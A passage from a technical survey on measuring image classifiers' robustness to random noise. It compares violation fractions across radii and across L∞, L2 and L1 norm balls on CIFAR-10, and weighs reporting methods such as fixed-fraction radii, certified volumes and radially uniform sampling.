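| VGG-16 | 5.7% | 20.1% | 47.8% | 76.8% |

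Wide ResNet-50 has the highest error rate at 4/255 and the lowest at 32/255. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 is the worst of the four up to 16/255, and VGG-16 is the worst at 32/255. On CIFAR-10, the networks rank in the same order at all four radii.

These rankings are less reliable than those under uniform noise because they depend on how well the noise model fits each network. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 has an error rate of 23.7% when the noise model uses the ResNet-18's own features and 13.6% when it uses the ResNet-50's. With the ResNet-50's features, all four networks have error rates between 13% and 14%. Part of the ResNet-50's lead in the CIFAR-10 ranking therefore comes from a weaker noise model. When the noise model uses the ResNet-18's features for every network, the ResNet-50 still leads the Wide ResNet-50, but by 2.9 points instead of 5.5.

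The noise models are also some way from the worst noise they could produce. A model that takes the image as input could still produce the same noise for every image, so at its best it should cause at least as many errors as a model without that input. But on the ResNet-18 at 16/255, the version that depends only on the image causes 15.8% errors, while the version that is the same for all images causes 26.8%.

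The radius used for fitting also affects the error rate. A noise model fitted to the ResNet-18 at 4/255 causes 40.2% errors at 32/255, and one fitted at 16/255 causes 47.5%. This 7.3-point difference is much larger than the Wide ResNet-50's half-point lead on CIFAR-100 at 32/255.

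## Can fractions measured in different norm balls be compared?

The measurements at several radii in the previous section use L∞ boxes, while Sutton and colleagues sampled from L2 balls. Comparing the two sets of fractions requires a rule for matching radii between the norms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that neither norm models human perception perfectly, so perception does not determine which rule to use.

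### The customary radii

Researchers customarily test CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, as Croce and Hein (2021) do in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the first two as fixed limits on its public CIFAR-10 leaderboards, and 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. It takes these limits from the literature, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. The three CIFAR-10 balls still differ greatly in volume and in the length of a random sample, because this criterion fixes neither.

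| Ball on CIFAR-10 | Variance of the change to one input value | Standard deviation in grey levels | Typical L2 length of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 8/255 | ε²/3 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | ε²/(d + 2) | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| L1, radius 12 | 2ε²/((d + 1)(d + 2)) | 1.4 | 0.31 |

The variances are special cases of a formula that Hinrichs and colleagues give for every Lp ball. The Lp norm raises the absolute differences to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root, and L∞ is the limit for large p. The variance for the box is familiar from the section on corners, and the other two have short derivations:

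- In the L2 ball, the relative distance ρ from the centre has density dρ^(d−1), as in the section on volume, so the squared length averages ε²d/(d + 2). By symmetry, each of the d values has an equal share of it.
- In the L1 ball, the points at which one value has risen by more than t form half of a smaller L1 ball with radius ε − t. The value therefore moves by more than t, up or down, with probability (1 − t/ε)^d, and averaging the squared change over this distribution gives the last variance.

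The L1 radius is the largest of the three, but the L1 ball has the smallest volume. The box has about 10^696 times the volume of the L2 ball, which has about 10^751 times the volume of the L1 ball.

Uniform noise from the L1 ball is only mildly sparse on CIFAR-10 at radius 12, although Franceschi and colleagues describe such noise as sparse, like salt-and-pepper noise. The average absolute change is one grey level, the largest change in an image is usually about nine levels, and rounding to whole levels leaves about 39% of the values unchanged. An L1 attack can concentrate the whole perturbation in a few values, but such points take up almost none of the ball's volume.

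Other studies use other radii. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, evaluates networks at two sets of radii, 2/255, 0.5 and 12, and 8/255, 1.5 and 12. Noise from the L∞ ball is the shortest of the three in the first set (0.25), and noise from the L2 ball is the longest in the second (1.5). Whether a network looks more fragile under L2 noise than under L∞ noise may therefore depend on which set the analyst picks.

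### Two classifiers whose order depends on the norm

Two classifiers can have flat decision boundaries at the same L2 distance, 0.04, from a CIFAR-10 image but differ in how much their nearest L2 violations change individual input values. If the first gives all 3,072 values equal weight, its nearest violation changes each value by about a fifth of a grey level. If the second depends on a single value, its nearest violation changes that value by about ten grey levels.

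For the first classifier, the half-space calculation needs only the standard deviation of w·δ. Within each of the three balls, the coordinates of δ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the weights have an L2 norm of 1, w·δ therefore has the same standard deviation as a single coordinate, which is 0.0181 in the box, 0.0090 in the L2 ball and 0.0055 in the L1 ball. The boundary is 2.2, 4.4 and 7.2 standard deviations away, respectively.

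For the second classifier, the L∞ ball contains no violations because it extends only 0.031 along each coordinate. The L2 ball is rotationally symmetric, so its fraction is the same as for the first classifier. In the L1 ball, the violating points form half of an L1 ball of radius 11.96, so the fraction is ½ × (1 − 0.04/12)^3072.

| Boundary at L2 distance 0.04 | φ in the L∞ box | φ in the L2 ball | φ in the L1 ball |
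|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all values | 1.4% | 4.5 × 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-13 |
| One value only | 0 | 4.5 × 10^-6 | 1.8 × 10^-5 |

In the L∞ ball, the one-value classifier never fails and the other fails about once in 70 samples. In the L1 ball, the one-value classifier fails about 100 million times as often as the other. In the L2 ball, they fail equally often. The reversal comes from the shapes of the balls, not from a mistake in sampling or in the choice of radius. An L∞ limit rules out large changes to any one value, which are the only changes that harm the one-value classifier, while an L1 limit caps the total change, so the values can't all change much at once.

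The fraction in the box is zero only when the boundary depends almost entirely on one value. If the boundary depends equally on two values, the fraction is already 0.48%, and with three values it is 1.0%. The fraction in the L1 ball changes more gradually as the number of values grows, because the heavier tails of L1 noise still matter when the boundary depends on dozens of values.

Attacks on real networks also produce reversals. Croce and Hein took an 18-layer network adversarially trained with L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for three epochs with a method that alternates between L1 and L∞ attacks. Under L∞ attack, the original network classified 48.1% of test images correctly and the fine-tuned one 44.3%. Under L1 attack, the figures were 7.7% and 48.7%.

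These are worst-case results, not violation fractions, but the half-space model suggests a possible reason that would affect both. For a flat boundary with margin m, the minimal violating radius is m/‖w‖₁ in L∞ and m divided by the largest absolute weight in L1. Training against L∞ attacks rewards a small sum of absolute weights, which a network can achieve by relying on fewer input values, and this brings the nearest L1 violation closer. Croce and Hein give a more general explanation, that the two attacks produce very different perturbations, so resistance to one need not help against the other.

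### A theorem for every norm

Franceschi and colleagues proved a result that covers all Lp norms at once. Let r* be the minimal violating radius in the Lp norm, and r_f the radius at which the violation fraction in the Lp ball reaches a chosen value f. For a linear classifier with two labels and a small enough f, their Theorem 1 states that

C₁(f) × F ≤ r_f / r* ≤ C₂(f) × F, with F = d^(1/p) × ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂.

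Here p′ satisfies 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, so it is 1 for L∞, 2 for L2 and infinite for L1. In the L1 case, ‖w‖_p′ is the largest absolute weight. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on f but not on the image, the weights or the input dimension.

The factor F comes from dividing r_f, the radius at which a fixed share of random samples crosses the boundary, by the minimal violating radius r* = m/‖w‖_p′. The best attack uses the weights differently in each norm, while random noise has no preferred direction. In L∞ the attack changes every value by the maximum amount, and in L1 it puts the whole change into the value with the largest weight. For random noise in a ball of radius r, the variances in the first table show that one value typically changes by about r/d^(1/p), up to a constant between 0.58 for L∞ and 1.41 for L1. The sum w·δ then has a standard deviation of about r‖w‖₂/d^(1/p). A fixed share of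 samples crosses the boundary when this standard deviation is a fixed fraction of m, so r_f is proportional to m × d^(1/p)/‖w‖₂.

Franceschi and colleagues' proof uses known bounds on the second and fourth moments of w·δ. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its mean, gives the lower bound on r_f. The Paley–Zygmund inequality, which guarantees that a quantity exceeds part of its mean reasonably often, gives the upper bound.

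The next table shows F on CIFAR-10 and, in brackets, the multiple of r* at which the fraction reaches 1% under the half-space model.

| Weights | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 3,072 values | 55 (41) | 55 (24) | 55 (17) |
| Random direction | 44 (33) | 55 (24) | 205 (62) |
| One value only | 1 (1.02) | 55 (24) | 3,072 (785) |

The multiples range from 1.02 to 785, and F predicts each of them up to a factor between about 0.26 and 1.02. The theorem guarantees this accuracy, which is enough to estimate the order of magnitude of a radius but not to convert fractions, because the fraction changes so quickly with the radius.

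When the weights are equal, F is √d in every norm. Proposition 1 in the same paper covers the case where w points in a random direction. For any p above 1, F/√d then approaches

√2 × (Γ((2p − 1)/(2(p − 1))) / √π)^(1 − 1/p)

as d grows. This is 1 for L2, 0.87 for L4 and 0.80 for L∞, so for all norms from L2 to L∞, F is within about 20% of √d. L1 is an exception. The largest of d random weights keeps growing relative to the others, and F approaches √(2d ln d), which is 222 on CIFAR-10. At this dimension the formula is still about 8% too high, since the largest of 3,072 random weights is usually about 3.7 times the root-mean-square instead of 4.0 times.

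L1 also behaves differently at small fractions. For p above 1, Franceschi and colleagues improve C₁(f) from a multiple of √f to a multiple of 1/√ln(1/f), which is the rate at which the radius shrinks under normal-like noise. This improvement fails for L1. When the boundary depends on one value, the fraction in the L1 ball is close to ½ e^(−dt/r), where t is the distance to the boundary, so the radius that gives a fraction f shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(1/(2f)). Because L1 noise has heavier tails, it still causes occasional errors at radii where L2 noise causes almost none.

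For deep networks, a version of the theorem replaces w with the gradient at the nearest boundary point and widens the limits according to how far the boundary departs from a plane. But the nearest point depends on the norm, so on a curved boundary the nearest L∞ and L1 violations may lie in different places with different gradients. F then still describes each ball correctly, but its two values come from different half-spaces, so the fraction in one ball does not determine the fraction in the other.

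### How well the prediction held in tests

Franceschi and colleagues tested the dependence on p with a formula that is the product of a constant, √d, the gamma-function term above (without its factor √2) and the distance r*. They trained a linear classifier that separated the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images and a range of norms, they searched for the smallest radius at which the classifier got 1.5% of uniform samples wrong. A constant of 0.72 fitted the results, and they call the agreement remarkably accurate for all p. The good predictions for VGG-19 mentioned earlier used the same constant, with distances found by an attack algorithm.

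It is surprising that one constant works for several norms, because under the half-space model it should not. In L2, the 1.5% radius for a linear classifier on MNIST is 12.9 times the distance to the decision boundary, whatever the weights, while the fitted formula gives 14.3. The error in the radius is small, but at 14.3 times the distance the fraction is 2.5% instead of 1.5%. In L∞, the half-space model gives 17.8 for a random direction, while the formula gives 11.4.

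The L∞ gap resembles the earlier one for VGG-19, and it would also disappear if the weights were concentrated, in this case on the equivalent of about 200 of the 784 pixels. This is plausible for MNIST because the pixels near the edge of the image are almost always black, so a trained classifier would gain little from giving them weight. The constant of 0.72 would then partly reflect how this classifier spreads its weights, and the fact that the same constant works for VGG-19 would mean that the ImageNet network concentrates its weights to a similar degree. The tests support translating a radius from one norm to another to within perhaps tens of percent, but they give much weaker support for translating a fraction.

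### Do balls of equal volume share their points?

One natural way to compare the fractions is to give the balls the same volume. The balls normally used have very different volumes, and the table shows how much of each one lies inside the others.

| Uniform sample from | Inside the L∞ box | Inside the L2 ball | Inside the L1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ box, radius 8/255 | | 10^-697 | 10^-1448 |
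| L2 ball, radius 0.5 | 21% | | 10^-751 |
| L1 ball, radius 12 | 37% | nearly 100% | |

Croce and Hein use radii at which none of the balls contains another. By volume, however, the L1 ball lies almost entirely inside the L2 ball, because points sampled from it have a typical L2 norm of 0.31. In *On the volume of the intersection of two L_p^n balls*, Schechtman and Zinn found that the fraction of the L1 ball's volume outside the L2 ball shrinks like e^(−ct√d), where d is the dimension, t is the size of the L2 ball relative to the L1 ball, and c is a constant. Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle (2017) give the rate explicitly in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for Random Vectors in l_p^n-Balls*. With the customary radii, that rate gives a fraction of roughly 10^-44.

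The exponent contains √d instead of d because a single large change can take an L1 sample out of the L2 ball. Schechtman and Zinn's proof shows why such changes occur. To sample from the surface of an Lp ball, one can draw d independent random numbers whose density falls off like e^(−|t|^p), then divide them by their Lp norm. For L2 these numbers are normally distributed, while for L1 their absolute values follow an exponential distribution, which produces large values more often.

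If the L2 ball is to have the same volume as the box, its radius has to be

√(2/(πe)) × ε√d = 0.48 ε√d

for large d. On CIFAR-10 this is 0.843. But samples from the box lie at a distance of about 0.58 ε√d, or 1.00, with a standard deviation of only 0.008, so the ball ends about twenty standard deviations short of them. Although the two regions have equal volumes, they share only about 10^-81 of it.

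The rest of the ball's volume does not lie closer to the original image than the box either. A typical sample from the ball is at a distance of 0.843 from the image, and it lies outside the box because about 120 of its 3,072 values have moved by more than ε. The box contains longer perturbations than this because it limits only how far each value can move.

The same happens for other pairs of norms. Sonnleitner and Thäle (2023), in *A note on critical intersections of classical and Schatten p-balls*, state the general theorem, which goes back to Schechtman and Schmuckenschläger. Two norm balls are scaled to the same volume, and the second is then stretched by a factor t. As the dimension grows, the share of the first ball inside the second tends to 0 if t is below a certain threshold and to 1 if it is above. At the threshold, the share tends to one half. The theorem covers every pair of different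 norms in which the stretched ball is not an L∞ box.

Kabluchko and colleagues derive this theorem from a central limit theorem for the length of a sample, which also gives the width of the transition. For the box and the L2 ball, the threshold is 1.19, the ratio of 0.58 to 0.48. On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball of radius 0.985 contains about 1% of the box, and one of radius 1.023 contains about 99%. The threshold is 1.36 for the box and the L1 ball, and 1.05 or 1.07 for the L2 and L1 balls, depending on which is stretched. All of these thresholds are above 1, so balls of equal volume share almost none of their volume when the dimension is high enough.

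The L∞ box needs separate treatment when it is the stretched ball. Sonnleitner and Thäle show that if a box of equal volume is stretched by any fixed factor, the share of any other Lp ball it contains still shrinks to zero as the dimension d grows. To prevent this, the factor has to grow like (ln d)^(1/p), because the largest of d random changes grows slowly with d. On CIFAR-10, a box with the same volume as an L2 ball has to be made about 1.8 times as wide to contain half of that ball.

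The customary radii on CIFAR-10 almost exactly match their critical case for L1. The L1 ball reaches the threshold when ε∞ = ε₁ × ln d / d, where ε∞ and ε₁ are the L∞ and L1 radii. For ε₁ = 12, this gives ε∞ = 0.03137, which agrees with 8/255 to four significant digits. At the threshold, the share of the L1 ball inside the box tends to 1/e, or 37%, the value in the table. The match is a numerical coincidence, and the same radii on ImageNet would not produce it.

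### Matching by volume, inclusion or noise length

There are several ways to choose L2 and L1 radii for comparison with a fraction measured in the box at 8/255. The table applies each of them to the two classifiers above. In the box, the fraction is 1.4% for the classifier with equal weights and zero for the one whose boundary depends on a single value.

| Rule for choosing the radii | L2 radius | L1 radius | Equal weights: φ in L2, L1 | One value: φ in L2, L1 |
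|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary radii | 0.5 | 12 | 4.5 × 10^-6, 1.6 × 10^-13 | 4.5 × 10^-6, 1.8 × 10^-5 |
| Largest ball inside the box | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Smallest ball containing the box | 1.74 | 96.4 | 10%, 18% | 10%, 14% |
| Equal volume | 0.843 | 35.5 | 0.4%, 0.7% | 0.4%, 1.6% |
| Equal noise length | 1.00 | 39.4 | 1.4%, 1.4% | 1.4%, 2.2% |

When the balls have equal volume, the fractions for equal weights are within a factor of about three of each other, which is much closer than at the customary radii. The balls share practically no points, so equal volume helps only because it makes the noise lengths similar, and that happens by accident because 0.48 is close to 0.58.

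When one norm ball contains another, yes-or-no answers about violations can carry over between them, but violation fractions hardly do, just as with two radii in one norm. A proof that the L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains no violation also covers the box of radius 8/255, while a proof for the customary L2 ball covers only a box of radius 2.3/255. The smallest L2 ball that contains the 8/255 box has about 10^966 times its volume. The violation fraction in that ball would therefore have to be below about 10^-966 to limit the fraction in the box.

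Croce and Hein use inclusion to derive a guarantee for an L2 ball from guarantees for an L1 ball and a box. Suppose that neither the L1 ball of radius 12 nor the box of radius 8/255 contains a violation. The largest L2 ball that fits into their union has a radius of about 0.219, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the customary radius of 0.5. For a linear classifier it does, because a half-space that touches neither the L1 ball nor the box can't touch their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both. By their formula, the hull contains an L2 ball of radius 0.61. Croce and Hein conjecture that this holds approximately for neural networks, and base their fine-tuning method on it. The argument concerns only whether violations exist, so it can't be used to combine positive violation fractions in the L1 ball and the box.

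To equalize noise length, the radii are chosen so that samples from all the balls have the same typical L2 length. A box of radius ε then matches an L2 ball of radius ε√(d/3) and an L1 ball of radius about εd/√6. For a flat boundary with many comparable weights, the fraction is then the same in all three norms, because the standard deviation of w·δ is the same. If the radii are not matched, the normal score z changes in inverse proportion to the noise length. A fraction of 1% in the box at 8/255 (z = 2.33) therefore corresponds to z = 4.67 in the L2 ball at 0.5, where the noise is half as long, or a fraction of about 1.5 × 10^-6.

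Matching the length also helps with some curved boundaries. A boundary's average departure from a plane, at the points where the samples fall, depends on its average curvature and on the variance of each input value, which are both the same for all three kinds of noise once the lengths match. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Gaussian and uniform noise is consistent with this, but it kept both kinds inside an L∞ box, so it is weaker evidence for L1 or L2 balls.

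The rule fails for boundaries that depend on very few input values, as the last column of the table shows. It can also fail on dark images if the analyst resets invalid pixel values, because the added brightness then depends on the average absolute change instead of the variance. For the same variance, L1 noise adds 18% less brightness than uniform noise from the box.

Resetting out-of-range pixels can decide the result on an entirely black MNIST image. For example, a boundary could depend on total brightness, with equal positive weights on all 784 pixels scaled to an L2 norm of 1, and have a margin of 11 times the standard deviation of one pixel's change before resetting. If the noise from each ball has the same length before resetting, about 98% of samples from the box violate the property, compared with 63% from the L2 ball and 1% from the L1 ball.

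## Which ways of reporting make fractions comparable?

A network's violation fraction can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude between two radii or two norm balls. Researchers have tried to avoid this by reporting a radius instead of a fraction, taking a root of the volume, testing perturbations of all sizes equally often, or reporting the highest fraction at any smaller radius. A plot of the fraction against the radius gives the most information but not a single number for ranking networks.

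### The radius at a fixed fraction

An analyst can choose a fraction in advance and look for the radius at which the network reaches it. *Radially truncated uniform distributions for probabilistic robustness of control systems* (Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo, 1997) defined this kind of margin for control systems, expressing the tolerable radius as a function of the accepted risk. Franceschi and colleagues' 1.5% radius is another example. Baluta and colleagues call their version adversarial hardness and measure it with the tool PROVERO.

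PROVERO takes a threshold, a tolerance and a confidence level, and draws uniform samples from the ball. With at least the chosen confidence, it returns "Yes" if the violation fraction is at most the threshold and "No" if the fraction exceeds the threshold plus the tolerance. For fractions in between, it may return either answer. Adversarial hardness is the largest radius at which it returns "Yes". Baluta and colleagues set both the threshold and the tolerance to 0.1% and the confidence to 99%. On a flat boundary, the radii at which the fraction reaches 0.1% and 0.2% differ by only 7%, so this tolerance hardly affects the measured hardness.

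PROVERO saves samples by testing easier claims first. For a threshold of 10% and a tolerance of 0.1%, a direct estimate takes over 55 million samples. If the true fraction is 30%, PROVERO can show that it exceeds the threshold by testing whether it is below 15% or above 25%, which takes only 4,246 samples. This doesn't work when the true fraction is close to the threshold. For three ImageNet networks, with both threshold and tolerance at 0.1%, PROVERO used about 650,000 samples per image on average.

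Reporting the radius at which the violation fraction reaches a threshold avoids the sampling floor. Even when no sample fails on either of two images at a fixed radius, their fractions usually reach the threshold at different larger radii, so a search over radii can rank the images.

The choice of threshold has little effect on the radius. In the half-space model, the radius is inversely proportional to the normal score z, which is 2.33 at a threshold of 1% and 4.75 at one in a million. Lowering the threshold from 1% to one in a million therefore only halves the radius, but checking the lower threshold takes 10,000 times as many samples. At one in a billion, the radius is still 39% of its value at 1%. So studies with different thresholds can be compared approximately if the boundaries are nearly flat.

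Baluta and colleagues compared hardness with the smallest radius at which attacks succeed, on 33 MNIST networks and five ImageNet networks, using 25 images for each network. They used PGD for the L∞ norm and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that misleads the network, for the L2 norm. The correlation averaged 0.858 with PGD and 0.844 with Carlini–Wagner. On the ImageNet networks alone, the averages were 0.72 and 0.65. The lowest correlation for any single network was 0.39, for a large MNIST network. With only 25 images, a measured correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.70 and 0.94.

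If the boundary were flat, the radius at which an L2 ball reaches a fixed violation fraction would be the same multiple of the distance to the boundary for every image, so the two would correlate perfectly. The correlation is lower than that, which must be due to curvature, several rival labels, or attacks that missed the nearest violation.

Baluta and colleagues suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks, but they correlate hardness with attack radius only within each network, and correlation ignores scale. If the hardness were ten times the attack radius on every image for one network and thirty times for another, both correlations would be perfect, yet the network with the greater hardness could have the nearer violations. The half-space model allows such differences in L∞. On CIFAR-10, the violation fraction reaches 0.1% at 31ε* if the boundary weights all input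 values equally, and at 1.002ε* if the boundary depends on only one value. Baluta and colleagues caution that hardness differs from the minimal violating radius and complements it.

If the fraction falls again as the ball grows, "the largest radius with a fraction below 0.1%" may lie beyond radii with much higher fractions. Using the smallest radius at which the fraction reaches the threshold avoids this problem, although a search that skips over a narrow peak will miss that radius.

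Fixing the fraction does not remove the dependence on the norm, as the two classifiers from the previous section show. Both have a flat boundary at L2 distance 0.04 from a CIFAR-10 image.

| Boundary | Radius at 0.1% in L∞ | in L2 | in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all values | 5.7/255 | 0.72 | 28.1 |
| One value only | 10.2/255 | 0.72 | 19.8 |

Comparing radii instead of fractions still makes the one-value classifier look more robust in L∞ and less robust in L1, but the gaps are smaller. At the customary L1 radius, the fractions differ by a factor of 100 million, while the L1 radii at a violation fraction of 0.1% differ by a factor of 1.4.

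### The d-th root of a volume

The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so taking the d-th root of a volume gives a length. Researchers have done this with the volumes of certified regions, the sets of perturbations for which they can prove that the label stays the same.

Certified regions from randomized smoothing are usually balls, so their radii can be compared directly. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, also certify ellipsoids, which extend further in directions where the classifier is less sensitive. An ellipsoid has no single radius. If its half-axes are rσ₁, …, rσ_d, its volume is that of the L2 ball of radius 1 multiplied by all the half-axes. Eiras and colleagues therefore define the proxy radius

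R = r × (σ₁ × … × σ_d)^(1/d),

which is the d-th root of the volume up to a constant. It equals the radius of an L2 ball of the same volume, so it is an equal-volume radius. They define it in the same way for stretched L1 balls.

The proxy radius is the geometric mean of the half-axes, so long axes can make up for short ones. If half of the axes double in length and the rest shrink to half their length, the proxy radius stays the same, but the nearest point outside the region is half as far away. Eiras and colleagues therefore add a stricter criterion, under which one certificate is superior to another only if its region contains the other's.

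In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) compare volumes without taking the root. Their classifier first reduces each CIFAR-10 image to 450 principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, and applies smoothing to those. Changes in the discarded directions cannot affect the classifier's output, so the certified region extends without limit along them. To get a finite volume, they count only the part of the region inside the cube of valid images and prove a lower bound on its volume. The last column of the table converts their volumes to equal-volume radii.

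| Method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Median certified volume | Radius of an L2 ball of equal volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 87.8% | 10^-4377 | 0.50 |
| ANCER | 87.4% | 10^-3881 | 0.73 |
| Projection | 85.8% | 10^-3175 | 1.24 |

Pfrommer and colleagues describe their improvement over ANCER as 706 orders of magnitude in volume, which is a factor of 1.7 in equal-volume radius. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with the same image size, 2,453 orders of magnitude become a factor of 6.3. The true gap may be larger, because the ANCER figures are optimistic: Pfrommer and colleagues left out the component that makes ANCER's certificates valid.

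A radius of 1.24 does not mean that all perturbations up to that length are safe. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the certified radii within the 450 components the classifier uses are similar to those of standard smoothing, so nearly all of the gain in volume comes from the discarded directions. They also show that attacks confined to low-variance directions can fool an unprotected network, so the extra volume is useful.

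Taking the d-th root of a violation fraction φ gives φ^(1/d), the relative width of a smaller box with the same volume as the set of violating points. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3072, a fraction of 10% becomes 99.93%, 10^-10 becomes 99.25%, and 10^-100 becomes 92.8%. The root avoids extremely small numbers, but it gives nearly the same value for a network that fails once in ten samples and one that fails once in ten billion.

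Taking the 3,072nd root overcorrects because a violation fraction does not grow like the volume of a ball. When the violations lie beyond a flat boundary, increasing the radius by 1% raises the fraction by roughly 6% if it is near 1%, and by about 26% if it is near one in a million. The root would suit certified volumes, which grow by a factor of about 10^13 when all the axes grow by 1%.

The d-th root of a violation fraction φ is not comparable between datasets, because it depends on the input dimension d. A fraction of 10^-10 becomes 97.1% on MNIST, 99.985% on ImageNet, and 1% for a network with five inputs. Yet a flat boundary with many comparable weights would be the same number of standard deviations away on MNIST and ImageNet. For images, φ^(1/d) is close to 1 + (ln φ)/d, so the logarithm of the fraction gives the same information more clearly.

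### Drawing the size and the direction separately

In *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems*, Chen, Zhou and Aravena offset the surface effect by multiplying a point drawn uniformly from the surface of the unit ball by a radius drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. Half of the samples then have a norm below ε/2 in any dimension.

The share of these samples that violate the property, here called the radially uniform fraction χ, is the plain average of the surface fraction ψ over all radii:

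χ(ε) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε ψ(r) dr.

Substituting ψ(r) = φ(r) + (r/d) φ′(r) from the section on volume and integrating the second term by parts gives

χ(ε) = φ(ε)/d + (1 − 1/d) × (1/ε) ∫₀^ε φ(r) dr.

The paper proves this formula for the safe share, and the formula has the same form for violations. On CIFAR-10, the first term has a weight of 1/3072, so χ is nearly the average violation fraction over all radii up to ε.

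Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ball of radius 1 divided into 20 layers of equal thickness. The system fails in layer 11, between radii 0.50 and 0.55, and in the last two layers, beyond 0.90, but is safe everywhere else.

| Radius | φ with d = 50 | φ with d = 3,072 | χ in any dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 99.1% | almost 100% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 2 × 10^-11 | 10^-657 | 5.6% |
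| 1.00 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 15% |

The ordinary fraction jumps between extremes because it depends almost entirely on the outermost layer. The radially uniform fraction is 9% at a radius of 0.55, where one layer in 11 is bad, and 6% at 0.90, where one in 18 is. Chen and colleagues consider the ordinary measure too conservative, but if the noise nearly always has a norm between 0.50 and 0.55, the ordinary fraction of 99% is much closer to the true failure rate than the radially uniform 9%.

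The method also needs far fewer samples, because a radius drawn uniformly from 0 to ε often falls below the next smaller value of ε too, so the analyst can reuse the result there. For any number of values of ε between 1/255 and 8/255, the expected work is less than that of 3.1 separate measurements. For ordinary fractions on CIFAR-10, the corresponding upper bound is about 6,400 measurements.

Chen and colleagues suggest using these cheap measurements to calculate the ordinary fraction, through the inverse formula

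φ(ε) = dχ(ε) − (d(d − 1)/ε^d) ∫₀^ε χ(r) r^(d−1) dr.

They report numerical trouble with direct evaluation at 36 dimensions, which they avoid by computing the result step by step from one radius to the next. Their largest example has 100 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the formula multiplies each measured value by 3,072 and subtracts a nearly equal number, so small sampling errors can become larger than the answer itself. The conversion from φ to χ is stable because it only takes an average.

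Averaging over radii helps little when the fractions are very small. If φ grows like r^g up to ε, then χ is about φ/(g + 1). For the flat boundary with equal weights at 10ε*, g is about 93 and φ is 4 × 10^-22, so χ is roughly a hundredth of φ. The norm still matters, because it determines which perturbations count as the same size.

### The highest fraction at any smaller radius

Reporting the highest violation fraction at any radius up to ε prevents a network from looking better merely because the ball has grown past its errors. Chen and colleagues plot the equivalent for the safe share, its lowest value at any smaller radius, which forms a lower envelope of the curve. In the layered example, the highest ordinary fraction stays at 99.1% between radii 0.55 and 0.90, while the fraction at the radius itself drops to 2 × 10^-11. The highest fraction up to ε is also the highest possible violation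 probability for a class of noise distributions, as explained in the section on volume for noise whose density depends only on its norm.

The justification for the distribution matters because a violation fraction is a probability under that distribution. Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998), in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, consider this probability meaningless without a reason for choosing the distribution. The fraction is 0% if the distribution avoids all the violating points and 100% if it covers only those points.

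Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, gave a reason for choosing the uniform distribution. They assume that the uncertain values vary independently within known limits, that deviations up and down are equally likely, and that the density never increases away from zero. If the safe region is convex and symmetric (reversing the sign of a safe change gives another safe change), then the uniform distribution has the lowest probability of a safe outcome in this class, so the violation fraction measured with it is an upper limit for the other distributions.

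*Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, a survey by the same researchers (Lagoa and Barmish, 2002), applies the result to a least-squares problem with 15 uncertain values. A worst-case analysis guarantees the required accuracy up to a radius of 0.0112. At a radius of 0.018, about 60% larger, the probability of missing that accuracy is only about 0.0001 for every distribution in the class.

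The half-space model meets the conditions if we replace the half-space, which is not symmetric, with the slab |w·δ| ≤ m, which is symmetric and convex. Noise in the class is equally likely to produce δ and −δ, so the probability that w·δ exceeds m is half the probability of leaving the slab. Uniform noise maximizes this probability, so for a flat boundary the violation fraction in the L∞ box is the highest that any noise in the class can cause. For a linear classifier with several rival labels, the safe region is convex but usually not symmetric. Lagoa and Barmish's argument for such regions implies that no noise in the class can cause violations more than twice as often as uniform noise does.

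The safe regions of deep networks may not be convex, and the uniform distribution can then be far from the worst case. Lagoa and Barmish describe an electrical circuit with two uncertain capacitors whose output must stay below 96.3 volts. The output breaks this limit about 31% of the time with uniform noise over the full ranges, but about 51% of the time with uniform noise over smaller ranges.

They also state a general rule, the truncation principle, that the worst distribution in the class is always uniform over a box inside the original one. The sides of this box may have different lengths, and some may be zero, so checking only smaller boxes of the same shape is not enough. For example, a network might fail when one pixel moves by more than half of its limit while another moves by less than a tenth of its limit. The violation fraction is 5% in the full box, and no smaller box with equal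 sides gives more. If the second pixel does not move at all, the violation fraction rises to 50%. An analyst can search all the boxes on a grid when there are two uncertain values, but this is infeasible when there are 3,072.

The worst case thus depends on the class of noise.

| Assumption about noise inside the ball | Highest possible violation probability | Includes independent Gaussian noise? |
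|---|---|---|
| Density depends only on the norm and never increases with it | Highest φ at any radius up to ε | Yes, for L2 balls |
| All directions are equally likely, and larger norms are never more likely than smaller ones | Highest χ at any radius up to ε | No |
| Input values vary independently and symmetrically, with densities that never increase away from zero | Highest fraction in any box inside the L∞ box | Yes, if restricted to the box |

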